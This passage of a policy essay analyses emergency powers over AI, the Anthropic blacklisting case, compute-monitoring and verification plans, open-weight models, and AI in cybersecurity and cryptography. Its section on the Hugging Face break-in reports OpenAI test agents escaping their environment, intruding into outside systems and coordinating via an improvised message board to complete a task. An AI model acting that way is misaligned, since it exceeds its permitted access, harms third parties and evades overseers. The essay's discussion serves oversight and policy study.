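Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's concern that "overly constrained AI models" might shut down unexpectedly and make military operations fail. That concern doesn't depend on Anthropic having bad intent, whereas Lin had looked for evidence that the company would sabotage its own model and found none. Neither side disputed before her that Anthropic can't alter or switch off a model once the Pentagon is running it. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) makes the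 best case for the Pentagon. Thayer agrees that national security shouldn't end judicial review, but thinks Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a critical supplier reserves control over lawful military uses.

That worry is a good reason to choose another supplier but a much weaker reason to punish one. The distinction matters for freedom because one of the disputed limits protected Americans from mass surveillance. In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposes companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The case was still open in late November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree because it has reversed rulings that favoured the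 executive in three major cases since 2018.

Neither supply chain law is technically an emergency law, and the president didn't have to declare an emergency to use them. A country could therefore write good rules for AI emergencies and still leave officials free to use other laws with weaker checks.

### Ackerman's rising majorities

In "The Emergency Constitution", the legal scholar Bruce Ackerman (2004) proposed a way to make emergencies end. He worried that each terrorist attack would lead to another round of repressive laws, so he wanted to give the government extra powers quickly after an attack and make them progressively harder to keep.

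Under the design Ackerman summarised in The American Prospect, the president could act alone for only a week or two. A majority of both houses of Congress could then extend the emergency for two months. The next two months would need 60% of the votes, the two after that 70%, and every later extension 80%. After about six and a half months, 21 of the 100 senators could end an emergency by refusing to extend it. Under current law, the president needs only 34 senators to keep one going.

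Only 41 senators supported the border emergency of 2019, so under Ackerman's rules it would have ended within weeks instead of lasting almost two years. Ackerman would also give opposition members a majority on the committees that oversee an emergency, and would have the government compensate innocent people it detained.

Other lawyers objected that Ackerman's plan concedes too much. Tribe and Gudridge (2004), in *The Anti-Emergency Constitution*, distrust all talk of leaving the ordinary Constitution behind in times of danger. Ackerman's plan would also allow suspects to be detained for a limited time on weak evidence or none. Cole (2004), in *The Priority of Morality*, objects that a time limit doesn't make it right to lock somebody up without good grounds. Cole's objection applies less strongly to AI. Switching off a company's model for two weeks may be unfair to the company and its customers,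 but it is much less serious than imprisoning a person.

Adrian Vermeule, a co-author of *Terror in the Balance*, thinks Ackerman's plan is self-defeating. Ackerman wants to restrain Congress because frightened legislators overreact. Vermeule argues that legislators with enough self-control to keep to the rules would hardly need them, while frightened legislators won't pass them. If Congress passed the rules in calmer times, it could repeal them by a simple majority in the next crisis.

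Vermeule's objection is only partly right. Congress was badly frightened when it passed the Patriot Act six weeks after the attacks of 2001, and it still put an end date on 16 of the surveillance provisions. The British parliament did something similar in March 2020. A sunset clause is an easy concession in a crisis because it helps win over doubters and doesn't constrain the government until later. But in 2006 Congress made 14 of those 16 provisions permanent. So legislatures do limit emergency powers in a crisis, and then often remove the limits later. Ackerman's rule of rising majorities would help, because openly repealing it is more embarrassing than voting for one more extension.

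Ackerman's plan also depends on having an opposition. El Salvador declared an emergency against gangs in March 2022. Its legislature has to renew the emergency every 30 days, a shorter term than Ackerman's, and was still renewing it more than three years later. Since 2024 the president's party has held 54 of the 60 seats, or 90%, so even an 80% rule wouldn't have stopped the renewals.

### Five tests for an emergency power

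These cases suggest five things to check before giving a government an emergency power over AI. The first is the trigger. Rights suffered more where emergencies were easy to declare, and the National Emergencies Act leaves the decision to the president. The trigger should be an event that outsiders can observe, such as a particular system breaking into other computers. A trigger such as "serious risk from AI" would let governments use emergency powers too early, as Frazier fears.

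Emergency powers should cover only the system that triggered them. Congress wrote the supply chain law for sensitive military systems, but Hegseth announced a ban on all business between Anthropic and any military contractor. A statute should therefore also state what officials may not do with it.

The risk of erosion grows the longer an emergency power lasts, and renewal tends to become a habit when the person who wants the power also renews it. An official might act alone for a few days, but anything longer would need approval from a judge or the legislature.

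Courts should review the use of emergency powers quickly, and someone has to argue against the government. The secret court that approved the telephone programme heard only from the government. In the Anthropic case, one court acted within a month and another left a similar designation in place, so a law should also specify in advance which court decides.

The test people most often forget is whether the government must pay compensation when an emergency order turns out to be unjustified. Suppose a one-day shutdown would cost a company and its customers $100 million and might prevent $5 billion in damage. The shutdown is worthwhile if there is more than a 2% chance that the danger is real, but an official who pays none of the cost may order it when the chance is only 0.1%. Having to pay compensation gives the government a reason to check first. The payments shouldn't be so large that officials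 hesitate in a real emergency, and a company whose carelessness caused the problem shouldn't get any.

| Test | National Emergencies Act | Designations of Anthropic | Ackerman's design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The president's own judgement | A "supply chain risk" | A major terrorist attack |
| Scope | Whatever the president can find in well over a hundred legal provisions | Military systems on paper, far more in Hegseth's announcement | A short list of powers |
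| Duration | One year, renewable for ever | No end date | Two months at a time, with rising majorities |
| Review | Congress, usually by two thirds | Two courts with opposite results | Congress, opposition-led committees and courts |
| Compensation | None in the act | No damages in Lin's order | Payments to innocent detainees |

The June order against Anthropic, which came without specific reasons, does badly on most of these tests.

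### What would settle whether a power over AI would be given back

By November 2026, anyone could use a newer version of Fable, so the public did not lose access to such models for long. But the government can still use the export law behind the June order to issue another one, so the end of that order doesn't show that the power is temporary. Better evidence that emergency powers stay limited and temporary would be a legislature letting an AI power expire, or narrowing it, while people were still worried about AI.

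Researchers won't be able to answer the question statistically soon. If emergencies raise the yearly risk of erosion from 4% to 7%, researchers would need roughly 900 country-years of each kind of government to detect the difference reliably, and there have been hardly any AI emergencies so far. They will have to study the first few cases closely, looking at whether officials publish their evidence, whether they lift an order once the developer has fixed the fault, and whether they use the power against a company that has merely criticised them. If the full appeals court rehears the Anthropic case, its decision will show how much proof judges demand when the government cites national security.

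The historical record could also be too reassuring. In December 2024, the president of South Korea declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Enough members got inside to vote 190 to 0 against it, and he lifted it about six hours after declaring it. It helped a great deal that South Korea's constitution lets a simple majority of the Assembly end martial law. But the country's Constitutional Court also credited the citizens who resisted and the soldiers and police who carried out their orders half-heartedly. How well past emergencies predict future ones therefore depends partly on how many people a government equipped with AI would still need to carry out its orders.

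## How much monitoring the control of AI would require

A government can't stop a dangerous AI system without knowing it exists. Thiel thinks this would mean monitoring every keystroke, and in Bostrom's panopticon everyone would wear a camera around their neck. If controlling AI required anything like that, it would destroy privacy even under an honest government. But watching everyone makes sense only if anyone might be building or running a dangerous system, and in 2026 very few organisations can build a frontier model.

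### Why frontier training is hard to hide

Growing a dangerous germ takes a small room and equipment that many ordinary laboratories own, whereas Barnett says that training a frontier model may take 10,000 or even 100,000 specialised chips.

As Miotti pointed out, the power that such data centres use makes them easier to detect, and only a handful of companies can supply the most advanced chips. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft agreement, by Scher and colleagues, describes two more bottlenecks. Two or three companies make most of the fast memory that AI chips need, and probably only two or three factories can run the process used to make most of the chips. This could change, because China is building its own supply chain. For now, a regulator could count most AI chips as they leave the factory.

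Chips that companies have already sold are harder to find. Scher and colleagues measure computing power in H100s, an Nvidia chip released in 2022. They think that data centres with the power of 100,000 H100s are easy to find, and that those with 10,000 probably are too. They are unsure about those with 1,000, and expect finding those with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult. Inspectors could therefore find a frontier project without entering anyone's home, but they might miss a small cluster in an office basement.

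### What inspectors would have to see

Tracking AI chips would mostly affect companies that own very expensive hardware. Several computers in known places could help to verify a chip's location by sending it a message and timing the reply. If the reply comes back within two milliseconds, the chip is less than 300 kilometres away, because no signal travels faster than light. This check doesn't reveal what the chip is doing.

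To check a training run, inspectors need to know how much *compute*, or processing power, the developer is using and for what. Power use and network traffic give some clues, but firm answers require access to the developer's records or staff. Developers may grant some of this access voluntarily. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says the company plans to have outside evaluators work inside it, with access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. This is intrusive for Anthropic but doesn't require monitoring the public.

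A finished model is much harder to track. It is a file of numbers, called parameters, and Barnett puts the largest open-weight models at about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Training a frontier model normally leaves copies on many machines, and a developer that deleted them all could not prove it to a rival country. Regulators can make developers guard the file and vet the people who handle it, but if the file is stolen, regulators can't tell how many copies exist.

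Monitoring how people use a model threatens ordinary privacy the most, because it may involve reading what they type. While a model stays on a company's servers, the company can screen requests itself, as many already do for signs of biological weapons work. Once its parameters are public, anybody with a few suitable chips can run it privately. A government that wanted to prevent misuse would then have to look inside private computers. Stopping a dangerous model from being trained is therefore much less intrusive than controlling it afterwards.

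### Two plans for enforcement

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes that governments treat advanced AI chips like enriched uranium. Sellers would need a licence that names the buyer, and officials would inspect data centres to check that the chips were still there. A chip could switch itself off if someone moved it to a forbidden country. The main purpose is to keep chips away from terrorists and small hostile states.

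For rival superpowers, Hendrycks and colleagues rely on a threat they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. If one country tries to dominate the world with AI, others will sabotage the project, so none has much reason to try. Rivals might begin by spying on the developer, then secretly spoil its training runs, then attack its power supply, and in the worst case bomb the data centre. Hendrycks and colleagues think that a treaty without verification would be ineffective, but that fear of sabotage might push countries to accept inspections.

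This plan would give foreign spies a reason to read AI researchers' messages, with no court supervising the spies. It also asks companies to vet job applicants more closely, and governments to share information about employees whom companies have fired as serious security risks. The plan needs no cameras in homes, and few people would be under surveillance, though some of them would be watched heavily.

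The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's plan has clearer limits. The United States and China would lead a coalition that banned any training run above 10²⁴ operations. Smaller runs above 10²² would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Owners of any cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it in a registered and monitored facility. Very few individuals own that much hardware, so the plan would not affect home computers.

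| What officials control | *Superintelligence Strategy* | The institute's draft agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Licences for sales, location checks | Registration of every cluster above 16 H100s |
| Training | Spying, inspections and the threat of sabotage | Ban above 10²⁴ operations, approval above 10²² |
| Finished models | Protection against theft, and no public release of models as skilled as expert virologists | No attempt to recall published models, but a ban on retraining them above 10²³ operations |
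| Research | Secrecy for sensitive ideas | Bans or supervision for work that makes general AI stronger or cheaper |
| Use | Customer checks and filters | Existing models stay available |

The United States has long inspected some businesses continuously, and hardly anyone thinks this makes it a police state. It keeps two resident inspectors at each commercial nuclear power plant, and American slaughterhouses can't operate unless a government inspector is present.

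The limits on research are harder to defend. Scher and colleagues concede that such limits are normally a bad idea, but propose them because AI improves through better algorithms as well as more compute. A limit on compute alone would therefore gradually lose its effect. Their draft would also restrict the design of better AI chips and forbid countries from funding, teaching or publishing prohibited research. Inspectors could interview researchers and track where they work.

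Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, and that perhaps a few hundred people are critical to frontier development. But about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and millions know the basics. A rule that in practice affected only a few hundred people would restrict freedom far less than one that covered every machine learning student. Under the draft, the coalition's director could move the boundary immediately if waiting posed a security risk. The change would lapse after thirty days unless the United States and China both approved it. That is a proper time limit, but a researcher's project could still become a crime when it had been legal a month earlier.

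Scher and colleagues also admit that a government could abuse the power to centralise hardware and track researchers. They expect the alternative to be worse, because between one and ten people might end up controlling a superintelligence. Someone who thinks superintelligence is decades away, or that many companies will share it, has much less reason to accept that risk.

### How better algorithms widen the net

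Both plans become more intrusive if dangerous AI gets easier to build. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how quickly this is happening. They combined the results of 179 models on 38 tests into a single scale of capability, and assumed that a model's capability *C* depends on its training compute *F*:

*C* = *k* log *F* + *b*

Here *k* is how much a model gains from extra compute, and *b* is the quality of the algorithms. They estimated *k* at 0.168 and found that *b* was rising by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a given capability therefore falls each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six.

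If a capability needs 10²⁶ operations today, it will need about 1.7 × 10²⁵ after one year and 4.6 × 10²³ after three. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s, the largest cluster that could stay unregistered under their plan, can perform 10²² operations in 7.3 days. Putting the two estimates together shows when such a cluster would start to matter:

| Years from now | Operations needed | Time on 16 H100s |
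|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | about 200 years |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | about 33 years |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | about 5.6 years |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10²³ | about 11 months |
| 4 | 7.7 × 10²² | about 8 weeks |

By late 2029, hardware that is useless for this purpose today could do the job in under a year. To prevent that, a government would have to register smaller and smaller clusters, and eventually gaming computers. Scher and colleagues say monitoring consumer computers might be impossible and would certainly not be morally desirable. This is their main reason for wanting to restrict research.

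Hardware gets cheaper too. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) cites an estimate that a dollar buys about 1.3 times as much compute each year. Combined with a sixfold annual gain from algorithms, this would make training 7.8 times cheaper every year, so a run that costs $100 million today would cost about $210,000 in three years.

These projections are very uncertain. Ho and colleagues could measure *k* in only three families of models, so their estimates range from no yearly gain to a fiftyfold one, which is wide enough to determine whether a policy is sensible or pointless. Three years from now, the job in the table would still take 16 H100s more than seven years under the older estimate of a threefold yearly gain, but only about 14 hours with a fiftyfold gain.

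The table may also overstate what small clusters could do, because many improvements help mainly at large scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example of a method that makes a huge training run four times as efficient but a small one only 1.1 times. The owner of the 16 chips would also have to know the best methods, which companies often keep secret. On the other hand, Ho and colleagues left out *distilled* models, which learn from a stronger model's output, so the sixfold figure doesn't include the shortcut that distillation could give a small developer.

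Developers might also split one large training run among many small clusters and connect them over the internet. Barnett suggests capping the memory of unmonitored clusters, or lowering the size at which owners must register a cluster. If these limits weren't enough, internet providers could look for suspicious patterns in the data customers send. That monitoring would affect ordinary people much more directly, even if the providers never read a message.

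### What happens to laws with a compute threshold

Legislators like compute thresholds because a developer knows before training starts roughly how much compute it will use. Scher and colleagues would rather limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that in advance.

The most common threshold in American debates is 10²⁶ operations, the figure in California's disclosure law. In December, Anthropic's chief science officer disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, had used less than that. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) adds that outsiders' estimates of the operations used had typically been too high. A law with this threshold can therefore fail to cover strong models from a leading company. The law may still bind the company if it has trained at least one model above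 the threshold, but duties that apply to each model separately may not cover its smaller models.

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that relying only on the threshold of 10²⁶ FLOPs had left the Hugging Face break-in outside the rules, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (凤凰网, 2026). Since June, Anthropic has proposed a threshold of 10²⁵. McCandlish expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most rivals, because the company believes it trains models more efficiently. But if algorithms improve sixfold each year, a threshold ten times lower makes up for only about 15 months of progress. Legislators would have to let a regulator adjust the number, or add a test that doesn't depend on compute.

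Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has suggested that companies agree on limits based partly on *loss*, a measure of how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. They would not cross a limit until they were better at understanding and monitoring their models. Kaplan is interested but sees drawbacks. Loss doesn't reflect the second stage of training, in which a model learns to write code and solve scientific problems, so a model could become much more dangerous without crossing the limit.

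A law that only requires reports can avoid much of this difficulty, because a developer can test a model after training and report the results, whatever the model cost to build. A ban on training needs a limit that applies before training starts, so it depends much more on compute.

Kaplan's disclosure also alarmed some supporters of an international agreement. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, pointed out that Plan A, the American and Chinese scheme to track AI chips, would make new algorithms public on the assumption that every cluster able to exploit them was monitored. If frontier models need less compute than people thought, small hidden clusters might become dangerous sooner. Another forum member, Vladimir_Nesov, replied that Anthropic's strongest models may well have used more than 10²⁶ operations, and correctly added that the danger depends on how much compute the dangerous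 capabilities need. Nobody has published a reliable figure for that amount.

### Models that anyone can download

A developer can also skip training and download someone else's model. The best open-weight models, most of them Chinese, are some months behind the best closed ones. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States alone stopped AI development, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If Chinese companies keep publishing their best models, an American company's filters might restrict access to a dangerous capability for less than a year.

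Some developers try to make their models safer before publishing them. The Chinese company Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released in October 2026. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous version had scored 33%, so the removal undid only about a sixth of the improvement. General programming skill probably accounts for much of the rest. Moonshot published the parameters in November, and by early December the model led the testing firm Artificial Analysis's ranking of open-weight models, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026).

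People who rent computing time can also undo such precautions cheaply, as Nielsen's example of the retrained model showed. At about $3 an hour, $300 pays for 100 hours on one H100, or roughly 2 × 10²⁰ operations. That is far below every threshold in the institute's draft, so the retraining would go undetected even under that very strict agreement.

A model can score well on a hacking test without being able to cause a catastrophe, and open models also help defenders. But publishing a model greatly limits what chip tracking can achieve, because chips that couldn't train a dangerous model may be more than enough to run one. Hendrycks and colleagues accept most open-weight models and want an international ban only on those that could help terrorists make weapons of mass destruction. Such a ban requires testing models before release rather than surveillance afterwards.

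### Barnett's closing window

Barnett's paper, *The Closing Window*, lists fifteen ways in which governments could lose the ability to restrain AI. Some involve hardware, such as chips that smugglers have hidden. Others, such as better algorithms, make compute thresholds less useful. A third group begins when somebody creates or releases a "catastrophically dangerous" model. The rest are political. People may come to depend on AI, companies may lobby against restraint, or the United States and China may go to war.

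Barnett thinks governments could reverse some of these developments. For example, a country that refuses inspections today may accept them later. But five are almost impossible to reverse: better algorithms, a new and cheaper way of building AI, the creation of a catastrophically dangerous model, its release, and the release of a model that can keep itself running without human help.

These dangers also make each other worse. If governments don't know where the chips are, a better algorithm is more dangerous because more people can use it undetected. Once a dangerous model exists, governments have to monitor how chips are used as well as which models are trained on them. This requires more intrusive inspections, which countries are less likely to accept.

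Barnett defines a catastrophically dangerous model very broadly, as one that can cause a catastrophe, substantially help to build another that can, or be modified to do either. METR attributed most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic to help from AI. If that counts as substantial help towards a dangerous successor, governments may already be losing the option of monitoring only training. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues thought the models that existed then were not obviously capable enough for this to matter.

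Barnett recommends five steps that would leave companies free to keep developing AI:

- Governments would find existing stocks of AI chips, fight smuggling and require new chips to report their location.
- Export controls would keep chip production in a few countries.
- Governments would pay for research on ways to monitor chips.
- AI companies would have to report dangerous capabilities, accidents and stocks of hardware, and employees who exposed problems would have legal protection.
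- The United States and China would start exchanging information about their data centres and models.

The reporting rules are the easiest to accept, because they would be useful even if no government restrained AI. Barnett's chip-tracking proposal would limit small buyers' direct purchases of chips and encourage them to rent computing power from large data centres instead. A less obvious drawback is that a small laboratory could then do the same work only for as long as a large company let it. Howard's worry about who gets to hold powerful AI applies here too.

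### Checking a data centre without reading its secrets

Inspectors could learn much less about a company, and still enforce a limit on training, if the technology for privacy-preserving verification worked well. Suppose that a treaty bans training runs above a certain size, and a company doesn't want foreign inspectors to see its code. A check might work like this:

1. The company regularly saves snapshots of its work and gives the inspectors a digital fingerprint of each one. A fingerprint is a short number calculated from a file. Nobody can reconstruct the file from it, but changing the file would change the fingerprint.
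2. The company declares what its chips were doing between the snapshots.
3. The inspectors choose some of these periods at random. A sealed computer inside the data centre, which both sides have examined, repeats the work.
4. The computer checks the snapshots against their fingerprints and compares the new result with the old one. It tells the inspectors only whether the declaration was true and the work allowed.

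Random checks can be very effective. If a company gives a false account of 1% of the periods and inspectors check 300 periods at random, they have about a 95% chance of catching at least one lie. But repeated training runs rarely give exactly the same result, so the computer must allow for small differences, and a clever cheat might hide something in them. The check also covers only chips that the inspectors know about.

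A cruder method is to connect chips with slow cables. With the methods of 2025, chips have to exchange much more data to train a model than to run one, so slow connections would permit ordinary use but make large-scale training impractical. Inspectors could check the cables without reading any of the data on the chips.

Parts of a monitoring system for AI already exist. Some AI chips can protect data while they process it, and the International Atomic Energy Agency uses more than 1,400 surveillance cameras in its nuclear inspections. But nobody has shown that a complete system can withstand a determined government. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that chip mechanisms good enough for rival countries would take two to five years to develop, and they had seen no significant progress by 2025. Barnett wrote a year later that the work still had to get beyond prototypes and demonstrations.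 Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that an AI system could inspect a company's code and report only a verdict, but they call this speculative.

Until the technology is ready, countries that distrust each other would have to let inspectors see much more or switch their chips off. Switching them off protects secrets very well, but it also removes AI services that people use every day. The institute's draft would rely on on-site inspectors, who could examine training data under supervision. Since that data may include medical or banking records, the draft requires a log of who looked at it and forbids inspectors to take it away.

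### What would settle how intrusive control must be

The most important unknown is the smallest amount of compute that can produce a dangerous capability. Researchers could safely study how this amount changes by using a harmless skill, such as solving a fixed set of programming problems, and measuring each year how little compute a small cluster needs to match an old frontier model. If the requirement fell sixfold a year even on small clusters, a law that relied on inspecting large data centres would be useful for only a few years. If it hardly fell, inspectors could leave small clusters alone for much longer.

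Governments could also test their inspectors by having one agency hide clusters of 50, 500 and 5,000 chips around the country while another tries to find them without searching homes or reading private messages. They could pay a skilled team to try to cheat the verification technology, then publish how often the team succeeded. If the inspectors or the technology failed repeatedly, enforcement would need more intrusive methods than its supporters promise.

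Someone might publish an open-weight model that runs on a few chips and can help an amateur kill millions of people. Inspecting data centres would then no longer prevent its use, and a government would have to search private computers or make the attacks themselves much harder to carry out.

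## Whether better defences can make strong control unnecessary

If attacks were much harder to carry out, a government could worry less about who has a dangerous model. The dilemma's third premise, that only emergency control can prevent disaster, would be false for any attack that hospitals, banks and power companies could withstand. Narayanan and Kapoor, who argue for resilience, assume that defences this strong are achievable. Computer security is a good test of this assumption because attackers and defenders there already use AI.

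### Why the same model helps attackers and defenders

A security flaw is a mistake in a program that lets an outsider do something the owner never intended, such as reading other people's files. A model that reads code well will find such mistakes for anyone who runs it. An attacker then writes a program that exploits the flaw, while the software's maker writes a *patch* that removes it. The maker usually knows the code better and can write a single patch that works for all customers. But the patch protects customers only once they install it, and attackers can exploit the flaw until then.

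The WannaCry attack of 2017 shows that an attack can do serious damage even after a patch is available. The US National Security Agency (NSA) had found a flaw in Windows and kept it secret for its own spying. Microsoft published a patch in March, hackers leaked the agency's tool for exploiting the flaw in April, and the attack came in May, 59 days after the patch. It disrupted about a third of England's National Health Service trusts, mostly through computers that could have run the patch but didn't have it.

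Repairs are still slow. Verizon's 2025 report on data breaches found that organisations took a median of 32 days to fix flaws in the devices that connect their networks to the internet, and fully fixed only 54% of them during the year. Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, found that attackers in 2023 began exploiting a flaw an average of five days after its patch came out. The two companies studied different sets of flaws, so the comparison is rough.

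Suppose owners patch half of the remaining unpatched machines every 32 days, and attacks begin on day five. About 90% of the machines are still unpatched at that point. If AI helped owners patch half of the remaining machines every three days, only 31% would be unpatched on day five. But if AI also let attackers start after half a day, 89% would be unpatched when the attacks began. Faster patching therefore helps only if patching speeds up by a larger factor than attacks do.

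Some machines will never get a patch. A hospital scanner may last for twenty years, and its manufacturer may have stopped supporting the software or gone out of business. If 10% of machines are like this, patching can't reduce the share open to attack below 10%, however good the AI is. Their owners have to replace them or disconnect them from the network, which depends more on having the money than on having better AI.

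### What a head start is worth

AI companies can help defenders by giving them a new model first. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, it gave access to about fifty organisations that build or maintain important software. Mozilla, maker of the Firefox browser, reported that month that it had fixed 271 flaws found by the model, compared with 22 found by an earlier Claude model. The result is impressive, but Mozilla has its own security engineers and a browser that updates itself. At the time of the announcement, Anthropic said that over 99% of the flaws the model had found across all kinds of software were still unpatched.

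AI can help with the repairs too. In the final of a contest run by the American defence research agency DARPA in August 2025, automated systems found 54 flaws planted by the organisers and patched 43 of them, at an average cost of about $152 per task. Someone still has to check that a patch doesn't break anything else, and a power company can't restart its control systems whenever it likes to install one.

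OpenAI has copied the practice of giving defenders a head start. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that the company decided in September that its Astra model had reached a "critical" level of hacking skill, and at first gave only trusted testers access to the strongest of those skills.

A head start does lasting good only if attackers would later have found the same flaws. If software contains a nearly endless supply of flaws, fixing 271 of them hardly matters. The RAND Corporation studied a stockpile of secret flaws in 2017 and estimated that outsiders discovered only about 6% of them in a year, which suggests that two groups of human experts rarely find the same ones. AI may change this, because attackers and defenders who run similar models on the same code will probably find many of the same flaws, so more repairs would remove flaws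 that attackers would otherwise have used.

Defenders don't have to find every flaw. A serious attack often needs several in a row, for example one to get into a browser and others to take over the computer. Suppose an attack needs three particular flaws, and defenders have an 80% chance of having fixed each one. If those chances are independent, the chance that all three are still open is only 0.8% (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). The attacker can try other routes, but each is much less likely to work than it was before defenders started fixing flaws.

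But the head start is short. The best open-weight models are only months behind, and when Moonshot tried to remove hacking material from one of them, the model lost little of its hacking skill. In June, the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that AI-powered attacks on advanced systems were months away (NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn*). In August, more than 100 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, wrote of a "limited window" to protect hospitals and water plants (Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026)). Unlike the intelligence agencies, many of the signatories gain from the alarm, because they sell security products or AI.

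The known attacks have so far been much less dramatic than the warnings. Anthropic says the Chinese group that used Claude in September 2025 targeted roughly thirty organisations and got into a small number of them, although AI did 80 to 90% of the work. In early December 2026, the delivery company DoorDash said AI-powered hackers had stolen customers' contact data over a month. Neither attack was close to a catastrophe, but it is hard to conclude much from this, because victims often keep quiet and the most careful intruders may still be undetected.

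### The break-in at Hugging Face

The best-known AI break-in of 2026 had no human attacker. OpenAI was testing its agents on hacking tasks, with some of their usual safeguards removed, when the agents left the test environment and got into Hugging Face's systems. *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) quotes Alan Woodward, a professor of cybersecurity, who doesn't think the agents had "gone rogue". They cheated to complete the task they had been given.

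OpenAI investigated and published a longer account in August. Its agents had also reached a Modal Labs customer's systems and an account at another service, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). A monitoring tool had issued an alert on 27 June. Staff traced the activity to agents using an improvised message board to move through the network, and decided the test didn't need to stop. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that OpenAI concluded it could have reacted sooner.

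The detection worked, but people made the wrong decision about what it found. Better software alone wouldn't have corrected that. A rule that certain alarms automatically stop a test might have, though it would also have caused some needless interruptions.

OpenAI also argued that models with these skills could help security teams find and repair weaknesses before attackers did. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, praised OpenAI's cooperation but wanted "broad access to AI for every defender, everywhere" (Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026)). Broad access is hard to combine with a head start for trusted testers, because a company that gives a model to every defender will also give it to some attackers. Limiting access to trusted testers works well for flaws in widely used programs, since each program's maker can fix them for everyone. It does much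 less for a small hospital with a badly configured network, because nobody with the restricted model is checking that network.

### The dispute over AI and encryption

Repair is slower when the flaw is in the mathematics. Much of the encryption on the internet relies on calculations that are easy to do and very hard to reverse. For example, a computer can quickly multiply two huge prime numbers, but nobody has published a practical way to recover the primes from the product. If someone found one, every system that relied on that difficulty would be insecure, and its owners would have to switch to another kind of encryption. Many have already started switching to *post-quantum* standards, which rest on different mathematics, because a large quantum computer, if anyone builds one, could break much of today's encryption.

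Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) described better attacks on HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature scheme, and on a reduced version of AES, a widely used cipher. The company published the attacks because they affected no system in use. Willison (2026) quotes the cryptographer Matthew Green, who thought there "could not be a better time" for AI to get good at finding such attacks, since the world was changing its encryption anyway.

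In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) disclosed more sensitive findings. Researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had reported the weaknesses to the government, and said they posed no immediate threat to the public and didn't affect the American post-quantum standards. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the companies hadn't broken encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough compute. Intelligence officials feared that China might steal the work.

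Two days before the joint statement, the New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and leave any further work to a small team that coordinated with the agency. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) adds that OpenAI's research chief had already told staff in mid-November to stop using the company's AI on problems that could break encryption, because a breakthrough could "melt the internet".

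In their joint statement, the companies said they had restricted access to the findings, would not publish their methods, and were adding safeguards so that their models wouldn't help anyone develop new attacks. They did not announce a pause, but they brought forward the switch to post-quantum encryption in their own systems from several years away to the first half of 2027.

The cryptographer and Turing Award winner Shafi Goldwasser opposes pausing or slowing the research, but supports careful disclosure, with time for repairs before anyone publishes a dangerous result (*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, 2026). Goldwasser argues that people trust a cipher because many experts have tried and failed to break it, and that no one can assume a mathematical discovery will stay in one country or a few companies. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption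 products, though the argument is standard among cryptographers.

A pause would be useful if the repairs could be finished before rivals caught up. If foreign laboratories are six months behind, a six-month pause at the American ones might give Anthropic and OpenAI most of the time they need to repair their own systems, but it would do little for everyone else. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, report that US government agencies have until 2030 or 2031 to convert their most important systems and until 2035 for the rest.

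Even a completed switch to new encryption will come too late for some data, because spies are already copying encrypted messages in the hope of reading them later. According to the mathematician Michele Mosca, data is at risk whenever *x* + *y* > *z*, where *x* is the number of years it must stay secret, *y* is the number of years the switch takes, and *z* is the number of years until someone can break the old encryption. If a hospital must keep its records private for 25 years and needs four years to switch, it should worry about any break within 29 years. No pause in research can plausibly last that long, so switching early is far more valuable than a pause.

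The companies tested their models, told the government about the discoveries, and withheld the details. Officials warned the public without causing a general shutdown, and eight large technology companies publicly backed the advice. No one has shown that any of this was compelled, and none of it required monitoring the public or taking a model offline.

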